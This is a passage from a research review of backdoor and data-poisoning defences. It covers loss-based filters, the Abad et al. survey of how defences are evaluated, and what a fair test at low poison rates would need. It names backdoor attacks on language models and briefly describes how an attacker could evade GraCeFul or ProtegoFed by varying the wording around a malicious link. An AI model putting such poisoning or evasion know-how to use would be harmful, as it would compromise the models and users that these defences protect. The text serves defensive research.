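Methods that isolate a fixed share of the data will isolate mostly clean samples when poisoned samples are rare enough. ABL isolates 1% of the data, which is 10,000 samples in a dataset of a million. If 250 samples in that dataset are poisoned, at least 97.5% of the isolated samples would be clean. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) first selects the half of the data with the lowest loss and later the 10,000 samples with the lowest loss. That smaller set can be mostly poisoned only if the dataset has more than 5,000 poisoned samples. A defender could isolate fewer samples, but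 doesn't know how many poisoned samples to expect.

Ranking samples by loss may still be useful without removing a fixed share of them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies backdoors hidden in benchmarks and in the training data offered to improve scores on them. It tests a filter that treats a high loss after two epochs of fine-tuning as a sign of poisoning. The filter's AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others, so it ranked nearly every poisoned sample as less suspicious than the clean ones. Treating a low loss as the sign of poisoning instead would raise the AUROC to 0.971 on the first task and 1.000 on the other two.

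This is good evidence that language models can fit poisoned samples unusually well, as the early-learning argument predicts, though it doesn't establish why. The test compared equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, so it doesn't show whether a low-loss filter could reach a false positive rate of one in 4,000 on a large corpus, where many clean documents, such as repeated legal notices, also have very low loss.

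### How researchers evaluate backdoor defences

In a November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues covered 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Of these defences, 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most experiments used ResNet networks. The most common poison rates were 1% and 5%. About 5% of the papers used a rate of 0.5%, and 10% used 20%.

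Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Around 5% reported running time, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Leaving out clean accuracy can hide failures such as ABL's collapse on ImageNet-1K.

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. Results on one dataset did not reliably predict results on another. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined low attack success (at most 1%) with high clean accuracy (roughly 66–80%), but on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was only about 12%.

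After most defences, attack success rose with the poison rate. With spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, it was 41% at a poison rate of 0.5% and 95% at 20%. Rare poison could still be harder to detect, because attack success can be low when the attack was weak to begin with, even if the detector found few of the poisoned samples. Poison at a rate of 0.5% also isn't especially rare, since it amounts to 250 images in CIFAR-100 and more than 5,000 in ImageNet-1K.

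Abad and colleagues also repeated one test ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a 0.5% poison rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run at a low poison rate is weak evidence.

Their 11 recommendations include publishing code, testing on both easy and hard datasets, and using recent attacks as well as old ones. They also recommend reporting running time, repeating experiments, and measuring what a defence does when there is no attack. If one method's settings are tuned for a comparison, they want the others tuned with the same effort.

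Abad and colleagues tested ABL and spectral signatures, so their experimental results apply directly to both. They used only images and didn't test any detector based on the DCT, so their results are not direct evidence about GraCeFul, ProtegoFed or MuScleLoRA. Their criticisms of method still apply to these defences. They acknowledge that 15 defences are a small part of the field.

### What a fair test would require

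A fair test would fix the number of poisoned samples, perhaps at 100, 250 and 500, and increase the clean data from thousands to millions. It would also include a run with no poison. Measuring small false positive rates requires a lot of clean data. GraCeFul flagged none of about 4,500 clean samples on FreebaseQA, but at 95% confidence its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/4,500, or 0.07%. At that rate, even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents in a million, only about 27% of the documents it flagged would be poisoned.

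Researchers should also report the poison rate in the data that the detector searches, which can differ from the rate in the attack. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on networks that process streams of events. The attack poisons 10% of the target class, but the detectors searched a pool of 592 poisoned and at most 3,000 clean samples, a poison rate of 16.5%. The paper discloses the difference and uses the higher rate in its calculations.

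The poison rate also affects detectors that judge whole models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deliberately used low poison rates in its main tests and attributes its low detection rates to them. It notes that the original papers on the methods it compares used much higher poison rates and reported much better results. Raising the poison rate to 10% improved detection on all four attacks that were retested.

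The test should vary the attacker's output as well as the trigger, so that a detector can't succeed just by finding repeated text. *TraceGuard* (2026) covers a wide range of attacks, testing a filter on 19 poisoned image-text datasets. It reports average recall of 98.4% with a false positive rate of 5.4%, while three other filters had average recall between 7% and 47%. However, if both of the filter's rates stayed the same at 250 poisoned samples per million, only about 0.5% of the samples it flagged would be poisoned.

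*SCR* comes closer to the necessary false positive rate. It found at least 98% of poisoned images in every setting on three datasets, and removed nothing from unpoisoned datasets. Under Adap-Blend, an attack designed to keep poisoned samples from standing out in a network's features, it flagged only 0.30% of clean images. If 250 images per million were poisoned, that rate and 98% recall would give a precision of about 8%. But SCR first looks for suspicious classes, and a few poisoned images might not make a class look suspicious.

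In a fair test, attackers would know how the detector works. Against GraCeFul or ProtegoFed, they could keep the malicious link but vary the wording around it, so that the poisoned answers have less text in common. A useful evasion test must first show that the attack succeeds without data filtering, and the test by Zhao and colleagues did not show this.

The tests of GraCeFul and ProtegoFed also included no models released after 2024. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a trigger, which would let attackers poison fewer samples and make the poisoned clusters even smaller.

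To find out whether the frequency step helps, researchers would also have to run the same detector without it, as Zeng and colleagues did for images. GraCeFul and ProtegoFed still need this comparison, at several poison rates. It could use existing attacks and datasets, starting with the 5,000-sample question datasets.
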